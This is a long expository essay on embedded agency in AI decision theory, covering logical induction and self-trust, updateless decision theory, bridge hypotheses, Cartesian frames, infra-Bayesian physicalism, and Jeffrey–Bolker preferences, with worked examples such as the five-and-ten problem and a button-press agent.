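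$$a + \delta_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b - \delta_n \;\Rightarrow\; P_n\big(\text{“}a < P_n(\varphi_n) < b\text{”}\big) > 1 - \varepsilon_n.$$

If the probability lies outside the bounds by more than $\delta_n$, the inductor gives the quoted claim a probability below $\varepsilon_n$. This property closely resembles the probabilistic reflection principle, but a program can satisfy this version. However, the error on any given day is positive and may be large at first.

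A logical inductor also expects its beliefs to improve. Its probability for $\varphi_n$ today is close to the average of the probabilities it expects to have on some later day. It can't foresee, for example, that it will become more confident tomorrow, because it would then already be more confident today. Its self-trust theorem goes further. Very roughly, it says that

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

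If the inductor assumes that a thousand days from now it will give some conjecture a probability above 0.9, then under that assumption it already gives the conjecture a probability of about 0.9 or more, even without knowing what argument will persuade it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this as strong trust in one's own reasoning process. Löb's theorem prevents the plant's controller from proving the corresponding principle about proofs.

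The formula is false if taken literally. Let $\varphi$ say "my later probability for $\varphi$ will be below 0.5". If the later probability is above 0.5, $\varphi$ is false, so today's probability for $\varphi$ given that condition should be 0, not 0.5. The exact theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp condition "above $p$" with one that turns on gradually as the later probability passes $p$. The later probability will be so close to 0.5 that the inductor can't tell today which side it will be on.

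The inductor also comes to trust the theory behind its deductive process. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day $n$ to the theory having no proof of a contradiction shorter than $f(n)$ symbols approaches 1 as $n$ grows. This trust comes from experience, like a mathematician's confidence in arithmetic after centuries without a contradiction. But the probability it assigns to the theory having no contradiction of any length converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor can extend the same limited trust to stronger theories if they are consistent. An inductor based on Peano arithmetic can learn to trust standard set theory for proofs up to any computable length, whereas the plant's controller could approve only weaker successors.

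### What the guarantees leave out

The criterion's guarantees all concern the long run. If we changed the prices on the first million days arbitrarily, the market would still be a logical inductor. Its prices on those days could treat it as certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four. The market would eventually correct the mistake, but the theorem wouldn't help an agent that had to act on day 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the known bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor, and that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and can't choose which questions to work on.

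The guarantees also depend on the modeller's outside view. Garrabrant and colleagues assume throughout that the underlying theory is consistent, a general claim the inductor never becomes certain of. Their definition of exploitation refers to all the worlds that the published theorems leave open, though no trader could examine even one in full. The theorist can therefore know that the market's self-trust has a sound basis, while the market reaches only growing confidence in particular cases. The market still improves on the plant's controller, which could not approve its successor at all.

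### Trust as not wanting to change another agent

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of preferences rather than proof. The trustor is an agent at one moment, and the trustee is an agent at another, perhaps the same agent later. The trustor trusts the trustee if it doesn't prefer to modify the trustee when it has the chance. The definition also covers a person deciding whether to alter a machine, or a machine that could manipulate a person.

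In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. After heads, an agent that takes the result into account sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. The earlier agent would therefore like to rewrite its later self, which it doesn't trust to pay.

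Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict by evaluating every action with the agent's original beliefs. In its first version, the agent's action after observation $o$ is

$$\pi^*(o) := \arg\max_a E\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $u$ is its utility, and the expectation $E$ uses its prior probabilities. In a second version the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues easily prove that the second version never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that includes a modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without one. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so there is no later decision to trust.

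The first version makes each decision separately, so its decisions may not work well together. Suppose it has to press a red or green button on two occasions. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability 0.8 to pressing red on the other occasion, pressing red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4, and pressing green has an expected value of 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

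The main theorem of *Understanding Trust* assumes away such failures and allows only modifications that change a single decision. Under these and some further assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It doesn't need to know which actions it will take later, only that it will choose them by the same rule, so it does what the Löbian obstacle prevented the controller from doing. But one of the assumptions is very strong: the agent's estimate of how good its later choice will be has to be at least as high as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They present all their results as preliminary sketches.

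The theorem also requires expectations about one's own expectations. The probabilistic reflection principle could supply these without contradiction, but no program can compute them. A logical inductor is computable, but it fits updateless decision theory badly. Its early beliefs can be almost anything, so the commitments it would have made at the start may be foolish. A second problem is that the agent's policy must specify what it does in each possible state of belief, but the inductor assigns no probability to being in its current one. On any day it assigns probabilities to finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all of those probabilities is far longer than any sentence in that set. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor with extra rules for these long sentences, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that some such rules will lead to a more realistic theorem.

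The formula for $\pi^*(o)$ also needs an expected utility for every action, including those the agent doesn't take, and prices don't reliably provide one. When the agent comes to know it won't take an action, the conditional probability of getting $10 from that action is a ratio of two prices that both fall towards zero, so it can be almost anything. A trader can't profit by correcting it, because a bet on what the action would pay is cancelled when the agent doesn't take it. The agent in the five-and-ten problem could therefore use a logical inductor and still be wrong about what it would get by taking the ten-dollar bill.

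## Can the line between agent and world be drawn inside an outside description?

The five-and-ten problem is easy for a theorist because she has already divided the universe into an agent and an environment that the agent plugs into. An embedded agent starts without that division. Even with a true description of every particle in the universe, it would still have to find itself in the description and work out which events are its own observations and choices. Several frameworks keep the outside description and try to draw the line between agent and world within it.

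### Naturalized induction

In *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), Rob Bensinger describes the problem of naturalized induction, which is that current ideal models of learning don't let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. He takes Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses to weigh its hypotheses, as the standard example of a Cartesian model.

His own example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives colours in groups of four (C for cyan, Y for yellow, M for magenta) and has to predict the next group:

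CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY, …

Cai assumes that it is the black tile in the middle of a 3 × 3 grid. Every tile is white, black or grey, and fixed laws determine how it changes. Cai also assumes that the four colours in each group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- Hypothesis A has a simple link between tiles and colours. Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. Its laws are complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third white tile.
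- Hypothesis B has a simple law. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes. Its link is more complicated, because a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

Law A predicts CYCM for the next step and law B predicts CMCM, so Cai can use the next group to decide which law to drop.

Each hypothesis has two halves: a physical hypothesis, which describes the grid, and a bridge hypothesis, which links the grid to Cai's experience. Complexity can move from one half to the other, but Bensinger warns against putting all of it in either half. If bridges can be as complicated as we like, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If bridges have to be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

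Bensinger doubts that an agent could do without bridges, because its experiences and its physical hypotheses are in different formats. A person sees red, but her physics describes quantum fields, and nothing in the experience of red reveals the physics behind it. A designer also can't write the correct bridge into the agent as an axiom, because she doesn't know for certain how the agent's experiences arise from physics, and the agent's hardware may change.

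The agent also needs bridges to its own hardware. Cai's calculations are far too complex for one black tile, so either they happen outside the grid or the world is more complicated than Cai thinks. Bensinger remarks in a note that no agent can represent itself completely, since it would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on without end. This is wrong for source code, because Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can represent its own source code completely.

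*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger's follow-up, argues that even if minds are physical, an agent with perfect knowledge of physics would still need bridge hypotheses. Learning takes one process that produces evidence and another that changes in response to it, and an agent with no link between the two would collect data and never use them. A purely physical universe doesn't require a single kind of representation. The only possible exception Bensinger knows of is updateless decision theory, which has no hypotheses to update, but he says he doesn't understand it well enough to judge.

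Death is a harder case. One participant in the discussion of that post points out that a complete bridge hypothesis has to cover physical states that correspond to no experience. The agent can't learn this part from its own experience, because it can't update after it dies.

In the comments on his *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Bensinger says that a naturalistic agent needs to know everything useful about the physical conditions for its own computations, not just when it will die. A commenter questions how much of this a designer has to build in. People start out as intuitive dualists but learn that drugs and head injuries affect thought, and a capable artificial learner could acquire a model of itself in the same way. AIXI can't do this, but computable relatives of it could. The commenter adds that the agent has to be able to learn safely, without dropping an anvil on its own head. The commenter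 seems to be right that a self-model can be learned, but the safety condition considerably weakens the objection. An agent has to predict its first fatal accident without having had one, so it must already treat its own hardware as the same sort of thing as other breakable objects.

This approach openly keeps outside hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant have the physical half of each hypothesis in mind when they say that Nagel would call such hypotheses "views from nowhere". They ask whether this is the right structure, and observe that it is "certainly not how we imagine babies learning". The bridge then adds the missing viewpoint. The theorist who describes Cai also keeps the modeller's outside view, since she can see the real grid. The approach does not require belief in a viewpoint-free reality. If two combinations of physics and bridge agreed about every possible observation, a metaphysical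 realist would insist that at most one was true, but Cai could use either.

### An agent that its environment computes

A bridge connects an agent's beliefs to the world but does not specify how the world runs the agent. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) starts with this question and presents a formal measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes, can modify, and limits in space and time.

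Orseau and Ring remove the line between agent and environment in two steps. First, the agent and the environment share storage, so the environment can change the agent's program. Second, the environment performs all the agent's computations, so the agent can think only as fast as the environment runs it. The agent then has no existence apart from the environment, and anyone designing it can choose only the program that the environment starts with.

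In simplified notation, let $\rho$ be a probability distribution over the histories that could follow from a starting program $p$, let $u$ be the utility of a history, and let $L$ be the greatest length allowed. The best agent is

$$p^* = \arg\max_{\ell(p) \le L} E_\rho\big[u(\text{history}) \mid p\big].$$

Suppose a robot's battery will run out in one minute. One program needs ten minutes to calculate the perfect route to the charger, and another sets off at once using a crude rule. The first would do better if thinking took no time, but on this measure the second scores higher because the first is still calculating when the battery dies. A program also scores lower if it lets water into its own memory.

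The $\arg\max$ requires somebody to compare all possible programs. Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines intelligence by "a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside" and selects an agent to put into the environment. The designer is in Alexei's position. For her, the history is a function of the program, so she can see at once that a program that takes the ten-dollar bill beats one that takes the five. The chosen program doesn't have this outside view, and the definition doesn't specify how it should reason.

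MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents in this setting that modify themselves and treat their future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, Fallenstein and Soares show that a naive agent can put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button once, on any day. On Monday it reasons that if it waits, its Tuesday version will follow the same rule and make sure that some version presses the button, so it waits. The Tuesday version reasons the same way about Wednesday, and no version ever presses the button. An agent that refuses to trust its later versions on such grounds faces the Löbian obstacle instead.

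Of these frameworks, this one depends most on the modeller's outside view, because the designer is part of the definition. The agent needs no outside hypotheses, since any program that scores well will do, and the definition is neutral on whether a viewpoint-free reality exists. The objection seems decisive if we want a theory of how an embedded agent should think. It is weaker against Orseau and Ring's definition, which is a measure for ranking agents. An engineer who tests robots is outside the robots, though not outside the universe, and $\rho$ could in principle represent her beliefs. But she is also an embedded agent, and the definition doesn't specify how she should form those beliefs.

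### Cartesian frames

Orseau and Ring settle in advance what counts as the agent. Scott Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) lets a theorist divide the same set of worlds in different ways. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds $W$ consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that takes each pair to a world:

$$A \times E \to W, \qquad (a, e) \mapsto a \cdot e.$$

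Consider a lamp on a staircase with one switch downstairs and one upstairs. Each switch is up (U) or down (D), so there are four worlds. In UD, for example, the downstairs switch is up and the upstairs switch is down. The lamp is lit when the switches match, which happens in UU and DD. If the agent is a person who sets the downstairs switch, the frame is:

| Agent's option | Upstairs switch up | Upstairs switch down |
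|---|---|---|
| Downstairs switch up | UU | UD |
| Downstairs switch down | DU | DD |

Swapping the rows and columns makes the person upstairs the agent and everything else the environment. In a third frame, the agent chooses whether the lamp is lit:

| Agent's option | Upstairs switch up | Upstairs switch down |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | UU | DD |
| Lamp dark | DU | UD |

All three frames contain the same four worlds, and those worlds give no reason to prefer one frame over the others. But the frames differ in what the agent can do. In Garrabrant's terms, an agent can ensure a fact if one of its options makes the fact true whatever the environment does. It controls the fact if it can also ensure the opposite. The agent controls the downstairs switch but not the lamp in the first frame, and the lamp but not the downstairs switch in the third.

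Frames define observation through the agent's options, because they have no separate channel for it. An agent observes a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact: for any two of its options, it also has an option that is equivalent to the first when the fact is true and to the second when it is false. The agent in the first frame doesn't observe the upstairs switch, because it has no option like "match the upstairs switch". It would observe the switch if it had all four options (up, down, match and differ).

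Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same fact if the environment has at least one option. Suppose the four-option agent, which controls the lamp, could also observe whether the lamp is lit. It would then have the option "make the lamp dark if it is lit, and lit if it is dark". Whatever the environment did, this option would lead to a world where the lamp is lit exactly when it is dark. No such world exists, so the agent can't have this option. The same argument defeated the forecaster of Ismael's contrary box, but here the conclusion is only that an agent can't treat what it controls as a fact it has already observed.

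A frame therefore leaves the agent's choice open, as the five-and-ten problem requires. It has a row for taking the ten even if the agent takes the five. But only one world is actual, so the theorist has to supply the rest of the table. Garrabrant's mathematics provides a way to compare divisions of the same worlds, but it doesn't give an agent inside one of those worlds a way to choose a division.

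Cartesian frames keep an outside view, since the modeller specifies $W$ and the function. The framework doesn't need outside hypotheses, because the agent may have no hypotheses at all. It is also compatible with a viewpoint-free reality, because every frame is about the same worlds.

### Is agency itself relative to a frame?

If the worlds don't determine where an agent ends, they may not determine whether there is an agent at all. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a reference frame. They take up Daniel Dennett's puzzle about which principles could decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot is an agent. They examine four properties that earlier writers considered essential to agency and conclude that each depends on a choice by whoever applies it.

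The first property is having a boundary. We can draw a thermostat's boundary to include or exclude the boiler it switches on. The second is being the source of one's own actions, which depends on where the boundary is and which variables we treat as causes. The third is having a goal. We can describe a rock as having the goal of obeying gravity, so we need a rule for which goals count. The fourth is adapting to experience. A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but whether its behaviour has changed depends on whether we count "heat when cold" as one fixed rule.

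The argument about goals seems the strongest, since without some restriction every object has a goal. The argument about boundaries is less conclusive, because some boundaries may be much more useful than others for prediction, even if no law of physics selects them. Abel and colleagues can accept that, since a rule for preferring useful boundaries is itself part of a frame.

The conclusion that agency is relative to a frame is compatible with a viewpoint-free reality. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the platform, and one description can include both facts. A realist can similarly include facts of the form "relative to this frame, the thermostat is an agent". She has to give up only the idea that her complete description lists agents without specifying a frame. The modeller also keeps her outside view, but she has to say which frame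 she is using.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The division between agent and world is a choice in frames and something the agent must learn with bridge hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose instead that if the agent knows its own source code, a hypothesis about the world can determine where the agent is, because the agent is wherever the world runs that code.

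They have several objections to bridges. A bridge that picks out a robot's camera may take more bits to specify than the laws of physics, and about as many as a bridge that picks out a clump of dust in outer space. An agent that relies on bridges therefore starts out finding it equally plausible that it is the robot or the dust. It also gives too much importance to its own senses. The event "every pixel goes black" is very simple to describe in terms of observations, so the hypothesis that the world changes completely after that event is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. Yet covering a camera with a towel shouldn't make anyone doubt physics. Such an agent also can't count a theory's ability to explain how the agent came to exist as evidence for the theory, because it takes its own existence for granted.

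One could reply that Solomonoff induction can learn a thousand-bit bridge with only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners may make many more mistakes. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the right password needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the password's length.

Their alternative relies on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set and judges each policy by its worst expected result among them. For example, a hypothesis might be that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that loses $10 on heads would evaluate the bet as if the probability were 0.6. Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian. This approach suits an embedded agent, which can't fully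 describe a world larger than itself but may be able to describe some of the world's regularities.

A physicalist hypothesis $\Theta$ is a joint belief about two things:

- $y$, a computational universe, which specifies the output of every program. The set of these is $\Gamma$.
- $x$, a physical state of the world. Each hypothesis has its own set $\Phi$ of physical states, so one may describe atoms and another tables and chairs.

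For instance, the agent may have no idea whether a program outputs 0 or 1, but believe that a certain screen lights up with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. No part of this hypothesis refers to what the agent sees.

### Which computations does a world run?

The bridge transform turns beliefs about pairs $(y, x)$ into beliefs about triples $(y, \alpha, x)$, where $\alpha$ is a set of computational universes that includes $y$. Roughly, $\alpha$ contains the universes that physics doesn't distinguish from the true one. If every universe in $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, that output affects the physical world, and Kosoy and Appel say that the world runs the program. If the outputs differ, the world runs the program only in part or not at all.

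The transform keeps a distribution over triples only if it meets a condition for every rule that replaces some computational universes with others. When we apply the rule, discard the cases where the replacement falls outside $\alpha$, and then forget $\alpha$, the result must be one of the distributions that $\Theta$ allows. Discarding cases may leave probabilities that add up to less than 1, which the formalism permits. The condition means that changing the outputs that supposedly make no difference to physics must not conflict with the original hypothesis.

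In the screen example, the two outputs lead to these probabilities:

| Program's output | Screen lit | Screen dark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The bottom row shows the overlap between the two cases, which totals 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. With probability up to 0.3, then, the screen could behave the same way whatever the program outputs. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability the transform allows for the program not running, so the world runs the program with probability at least 0.7. The overlap would be 1 if the screen's behavior did not depend on the program, and 0 if the screen always displayed the output correctly.

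The transform gives only a lower limit on which programs a world runs. It can't rule out any other program, because a closer look could reveal some tiny feature of the world that depends on that program.

The agent finds itself by checking on which inputs the world runs the agent's source code. A hypothesis may contain no copies of the agent, one copy, or many. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the cases in which its program follows that policy, and takes the worst expected loss among them. The policy has to match the program's output only on histories that the agent really went through, so the agent is not responsible for copies with false memories.

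In the example of the two bills, the hypothesis leaves completely open whether the agent's program outputs 5 or 10, and the agent gets whatever amount the program outputs. To evaluate taking the ten, the agent keeps the cases where the output is 10, and in all of them it gets $10. It never has to divide by a probability of zero, because it has no probability for its own choice.

In the discussion of the post, Kosoy says that this openness is essential. With ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, most policies would contradict what the agent already believes about its own output, and the formalism treats a contradictory policy as leading to "Nirvana", the best possible outcome. An agent that was certain it wouldn't take an action would therefore choose that action, much as the chicken rule makes an agent take any action it can prove it won't take. So the framework handles the two bills well if the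 agent's hypotheses leave its output open, but it doesn't explain how they would stay open for an agent that could work out its own output.

The theory also gives the right answers when the boundary is sharp. Kosoy and Appel show that their agent then evaluates policies as a Cartesian agent would, provided that the programs on its computer are independent of its own. If the agent can simulate itself, the two agents evaluate policies differently, because a physicalist agent should expect to experience the simulations. The theory is still incomplete. The original version covers only finite sets, Kosoy and Appel call their rule about false memories tentative, and they had not yet proved that their agent learns faster than a Cartesian one.

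### The monotonicity principle

Each hypothesis has its own list of physical states, so an agent can't define its goals in terms of any one list. Kosoy and Appel attach value to computations instead. A selfish agent cares about runs of its own code, while an agent that wants diamonds cares about computations that simulate the physics of diamonds. But an agent's values must satisfy what they call the monotonicity principle: running more computations can never make things worse.

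The principle holds in this theory because the agent can never rule out that the world runs a given extra program, and it judges every policy by the worst case. If the agent preferred that a program not run, the worst case would include that program whatever the agent did, so the preference would not affect its choices.

Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose we give it the losses in the second column below, so that it would rather not exist than be in the red room. Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent will behave as if it had the losses in the last column. Each of these is the highest loss among the listed case and all cases with more experiences.

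| Experiences that the world runs | Intended loss | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Red only | 9 | 9 |
| Green only | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The agent now considers not existing as bad as the red room, and has no reason to avoid adding the red room to the green one. In general, for a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself is never bad. For an unselfish agent, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything it cares about.

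People don't seem to be like this, since they can easily imagine worlds that are worse than an empty one. Kosoy and Appel consider four replies, roughly from most to least plausible:

- Human beings are not perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make them so, and for most of history people thought of their minds as special.
- The formalism is mistaken. Kosoy and Appel know a cheap way to remove the principle, but the theory would then no longer guarantee that a more detailed description of the world narrows down which programs it runs.
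- No agent can be certain that death is the end. What looks like a preference for death over suffering may come from giving some probability to an afterlife.
- The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.

The third reply is hard to believe of people who are confident that death is the end and still consider some lives worse than no life at all. The first is more plausible, but it means the theory doesn't yet describe human agents. About a year after the post appeared, Kosoy still thought the strongest objection came from the principle, and said every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She also still considered the theory her best guess about naturalized induction.

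Infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps the modeller's outside view. Its hypotheses are also more fully outside descriptions than Cai's, because they contain no separate bridge marking where the agent is. Whether it also supports a viewpoint-free reality depends on whether there is an objective fact about which programs a world runs. Under the theory, the universe always counts as running "2 + 2", because the agent already knows the output and so has no alternative to compare it with. More generally, if a hypothesis includes some fact about computations, the bridge transform treats that fact as physically present. Which programs a world runs therefore seems to depend on what the agent knows.

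Kosoy and Appel suggest a solution. The agent is part of the world, so when it learns a fact about a program, its physical state comes to depend on that fact. A second agent who knows that the first is rational and will learn the fact should therefore agree that the fact is physically present. This could explain why agents who know enough about each other agree on which programs the world runs, but it doesn't settle which programs an uninhabited world runs, and they leave that question open.

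## Can a theory start from the agent's standpoint instead?

Bridge hypotheses, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesian physicalism all start with a description of the world and then need a way to find the agent in it. A theory could instead start with what the agent can think, observe and do, and have the agent work out what the world is like from there. The agent would then need no hypotheses that describe the world from outside, so it would not have to find itself in one.

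### Preferences without worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, takes this approach to an agent's preferences. He calls the view he rejects reductive utility, and it makes three claims:

- The agent's beliefs are about possible worlds, and each world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, such as the position and momentum of every particle.
- A function gives each world a number, its utility, and this function represents the agent's preferences.
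- A program can compute the function to any desired accuracy.

Demski admits this may be a straw man, since he has never seen anyone defend all of it in writing, but he expects many people assume most of it.

The view fits badly with what people care about. Someone who values beauty and consciousness doesn't value any arrangement of quarks as such. If a world is just a list of facts about quarks, her utility function has to contain detectors for beauty and consciousness. An agent may also change its mind about physics. If its utility function takes particles as input and the agent then learns that the world consists of fields, the function no longer applies to anything the agent thinks exists. Researchers call this an ontological crisis.

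Demski's alternative is a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. Its basic objects are events, such as "it rains tomorrow", which we can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Standard probability theory builds events out of worlds, but Jeffrey and Bolker simply assume the events. A world would be an event so specific that it settles every question, and the theory doesn't need any. In fact, Bolker's axioms imply that there are none, because we can always split an event into more detailed ones. (Demski doubts that Jeffrey was committed to that as a matter of philosophy.)

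Each event has a probability and a desirability, which is roughly how good the agent would consider the news that the event is true. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both happen, the two quantities have to satisfy an averaging rule:

$$\text{des}(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,\text{des}(A) + P(B)\,\text{des}(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

For example, suppose a woman is thinking about tomorrow's picnic. She gives dry, windy weather probability 0.3 and desirability 10, and dry, calm weather probability 0.5 and desirability 26. The desirability of dry weather is then (0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 26) / 0.8 = 20. If rain has probability 0.2 and desirability −10, the picnic has desirability 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−10) = 14. She could split calm weather further, into calm with wasps and calm without, and continue indefinitely. A reductive theorist would start with the utility of every complete world and calculate the rest by averaging.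 She starts instead with whatever judgements she has, and if they break the rule, she knows she has to change one of them.

Tables and chairs therefore have the same standing as quarks, since the agent infers both from experience. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have even an approximate utility function, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. A commenter on the essay reports the opposite. He judges an action by imagining its possible outcomes, asking how likely and how good each one is, and combining the answers, and he thinks Jeffrey and Bolker want him to pretend he doesn't. But the woman judges her picnic in just this way under their theory, which only drops the requirement that outcomes be complete worlds.

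### The button

Demski's main example is a button the agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write each world as an endless string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 on the day of the press, so 0001000… means a press on day 4.

No program can compute this utility function, even roughly. A program that computed it with an error of at most 1 would have to output a number close to −10 for the string with no 1 in it, after reading finitely many digits, say a thousand. Given a string whose only 1 is at digit 1,001, it would read the same thousand zeros and produce the same output, but this string is worth 10. A computable utility function has to be continuous, meaning that digits far enough along the string can make only a small difference.

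Reductive utility therefore rules these preferences out. A defender may welcome this, because it also removes the paradox of the agent that puts off pressing the button for ever. Demski thinks the preferences look legitimate and we should give up the restriction instead.

An agent that follows Jeffrey and Bolker doesn't evaluate whole strings. It needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it revises as the days go by. Suppose it starts by giving probability 1/2 to never pressing, 1/4 to pressing on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. Each day without a press makes "never" more likely:

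| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Desirability of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

A program can compute every number here, but not the utility of a whole string. Pressing the button now has desirability 10, so the agent presses it.

Demski acknowledges that this does not solve the original paradox. The agent that Fallenstein and Soares described went wrong in its proofs about its later versions, and the probabilities in the table leave out that reasoning. They also make the choice easy, because the agent gains nothing by delaying.

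Suppose instead that the payoff for pressing starts at 10 and doubles with each day of delay. An agent that is 70% sure it will press eventually expects at least 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 from waiting, so it waits. The next day, pressing pays 20 and waiting is worth at least 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 25. If the agent stays 70% sure, it never presses, and no number of days without a press can prove its confidence misplaced. Demski accepts that an agent using logical induction could procrastinate forever when delay has real benefits, because a logical inductor need not converge to the truth about whether something will ever happen. He regards such an agent as coherent but fallible, and wants to find a way for people to correct one they have built.

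The doubling payoff also illustrates a complaint in the comments that there may be no best plan when preferences are discontinuous. Pressing a day later is always better, but never pressing is worst of all. Demski would settle for a limit on how much the agent loses.

### How much the missing worlds help

A critical review under the essay, apparently by Kosoy, agrees that ontology is a real problem but finds only a hint of a solution. A complete theory would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it revises their desirability after an observation. It would also have to prove that agents who follow it do well. Demski expects logical induction to provide all this, but the reviewer thinks he hasn't shown that it does. The reviewer adds that solving the problem doesn't require giving up utility functions, because infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps them, though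 it imposes the monotonicity principle.

On computability, the review doubts that anyone needs preferences like those about the button, and recommends understanding the computable case first. It then changes the example so that someone chooses a program at random by flipping a coin for each bit, and a machine presses the button on day $n$ if the program halts after exactly $n$ steps. A computer can simulate this day by day, so the probabilities for any finite stretch of days are computable. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This number, Chaitin's constant Ω, is uncomputable, because anyone who knew its first $k$ binary digits could work out which programs of up to $k$ bits halt. The situation's desirability is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω), or 20Ω − 10, so the agent can't compute that either.

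The example shows that giving up worlds doesn't make an agent's expectations computable. It is a weaker objection to the idea that expectations come first, since an agent could run many programs for a while, estimate Ω, and improve the estimate later. In a reply to another reader, Demski admits that he had combined the claim about computability with two separate points, that beliefs don't need worlds and that preferences don't need them either. Those two points don't depend on the claim about computability. He adds that Jeffrey seems to have had most of these insights decades earlier.

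A theorist can always restore the worlds that the theory leaves out, and the agent still never has to think about them. The mathematician Marshall Stone proved in 1936 that sets of points can represent any system of events that obeys the usual laws for "and", "or" and "not". Each point corresponds to a consistent list of events that settles every question the system can express, so it can serve as a world.

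This could help with Kaplan's problem, but only if the theory is modified to let an agent combine just finitely many events at a time. Kaplan's contradiction uses the proposition that the thinker's only thought is false, which combines infinitely many cases, one for each proposition he might be thinking. An agent in the modified theory may have no event for that proposition, and then every event it has could be someone's only thought. Bolker's axioms allow infinite combinations, so under them the contradiction returns. The modified agent also couldn't express a simple fact about its own error, as happened when only measurable propositions were thinkable.

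The theory also does not help the agent that has to choose between five and ten dollars. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, the averaging rule leaves the desirability of "I take the ten" undefined, as the usual formula did.

### Laws that an agent could refute

Jessica Taylor, one of the researchers behind reflective oracles, starts from what an agent can do rather than from what it can think, as Demski does. Her critical agential account treats an agent that observes, thinks and acts as basic. "Critical" alludes to Popper's critical rationalism, which holds that theories are guesses that people try to refute. Decision theorists usually begin with physics, use it to work out what each action would lead to, and then define an agent as something that chooses actions by their consequences. Taylor reverses this order, explaining consequences in terms of what an agent could do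 and physical laws in terms of consequences.

On Taylor's account, what a claim means depends on how an agent could falsify it. For example, an agent could falsify the claim "If someone strikes this match, it will light" by striking the match and seeing that it doesn't light. An agent that can't reach the match can't test the claim, so claims about causes are relative to an agent's abilities. Taylor compares this to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which treats interventions as basic.

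A physical law covers many such claims at once. Suppose an agent can choose the height from which an object falls, while a camera prints the object's height every millisecond, to the nearest millimetre. The law that gravity is constant predicts the whole printout for each choice. An object that starts at 20,000 mm should be at about 15,095 mm after one second. If the law fails at some height, the agent can choose that height and refute the law. The agent can't test whether gravity is constant everywhere, so the law it can falsify covers only the heights it can choose, to the precision of its camera. It also has to assume that the printout comes from the camera, which is a small bridge hypothesis.

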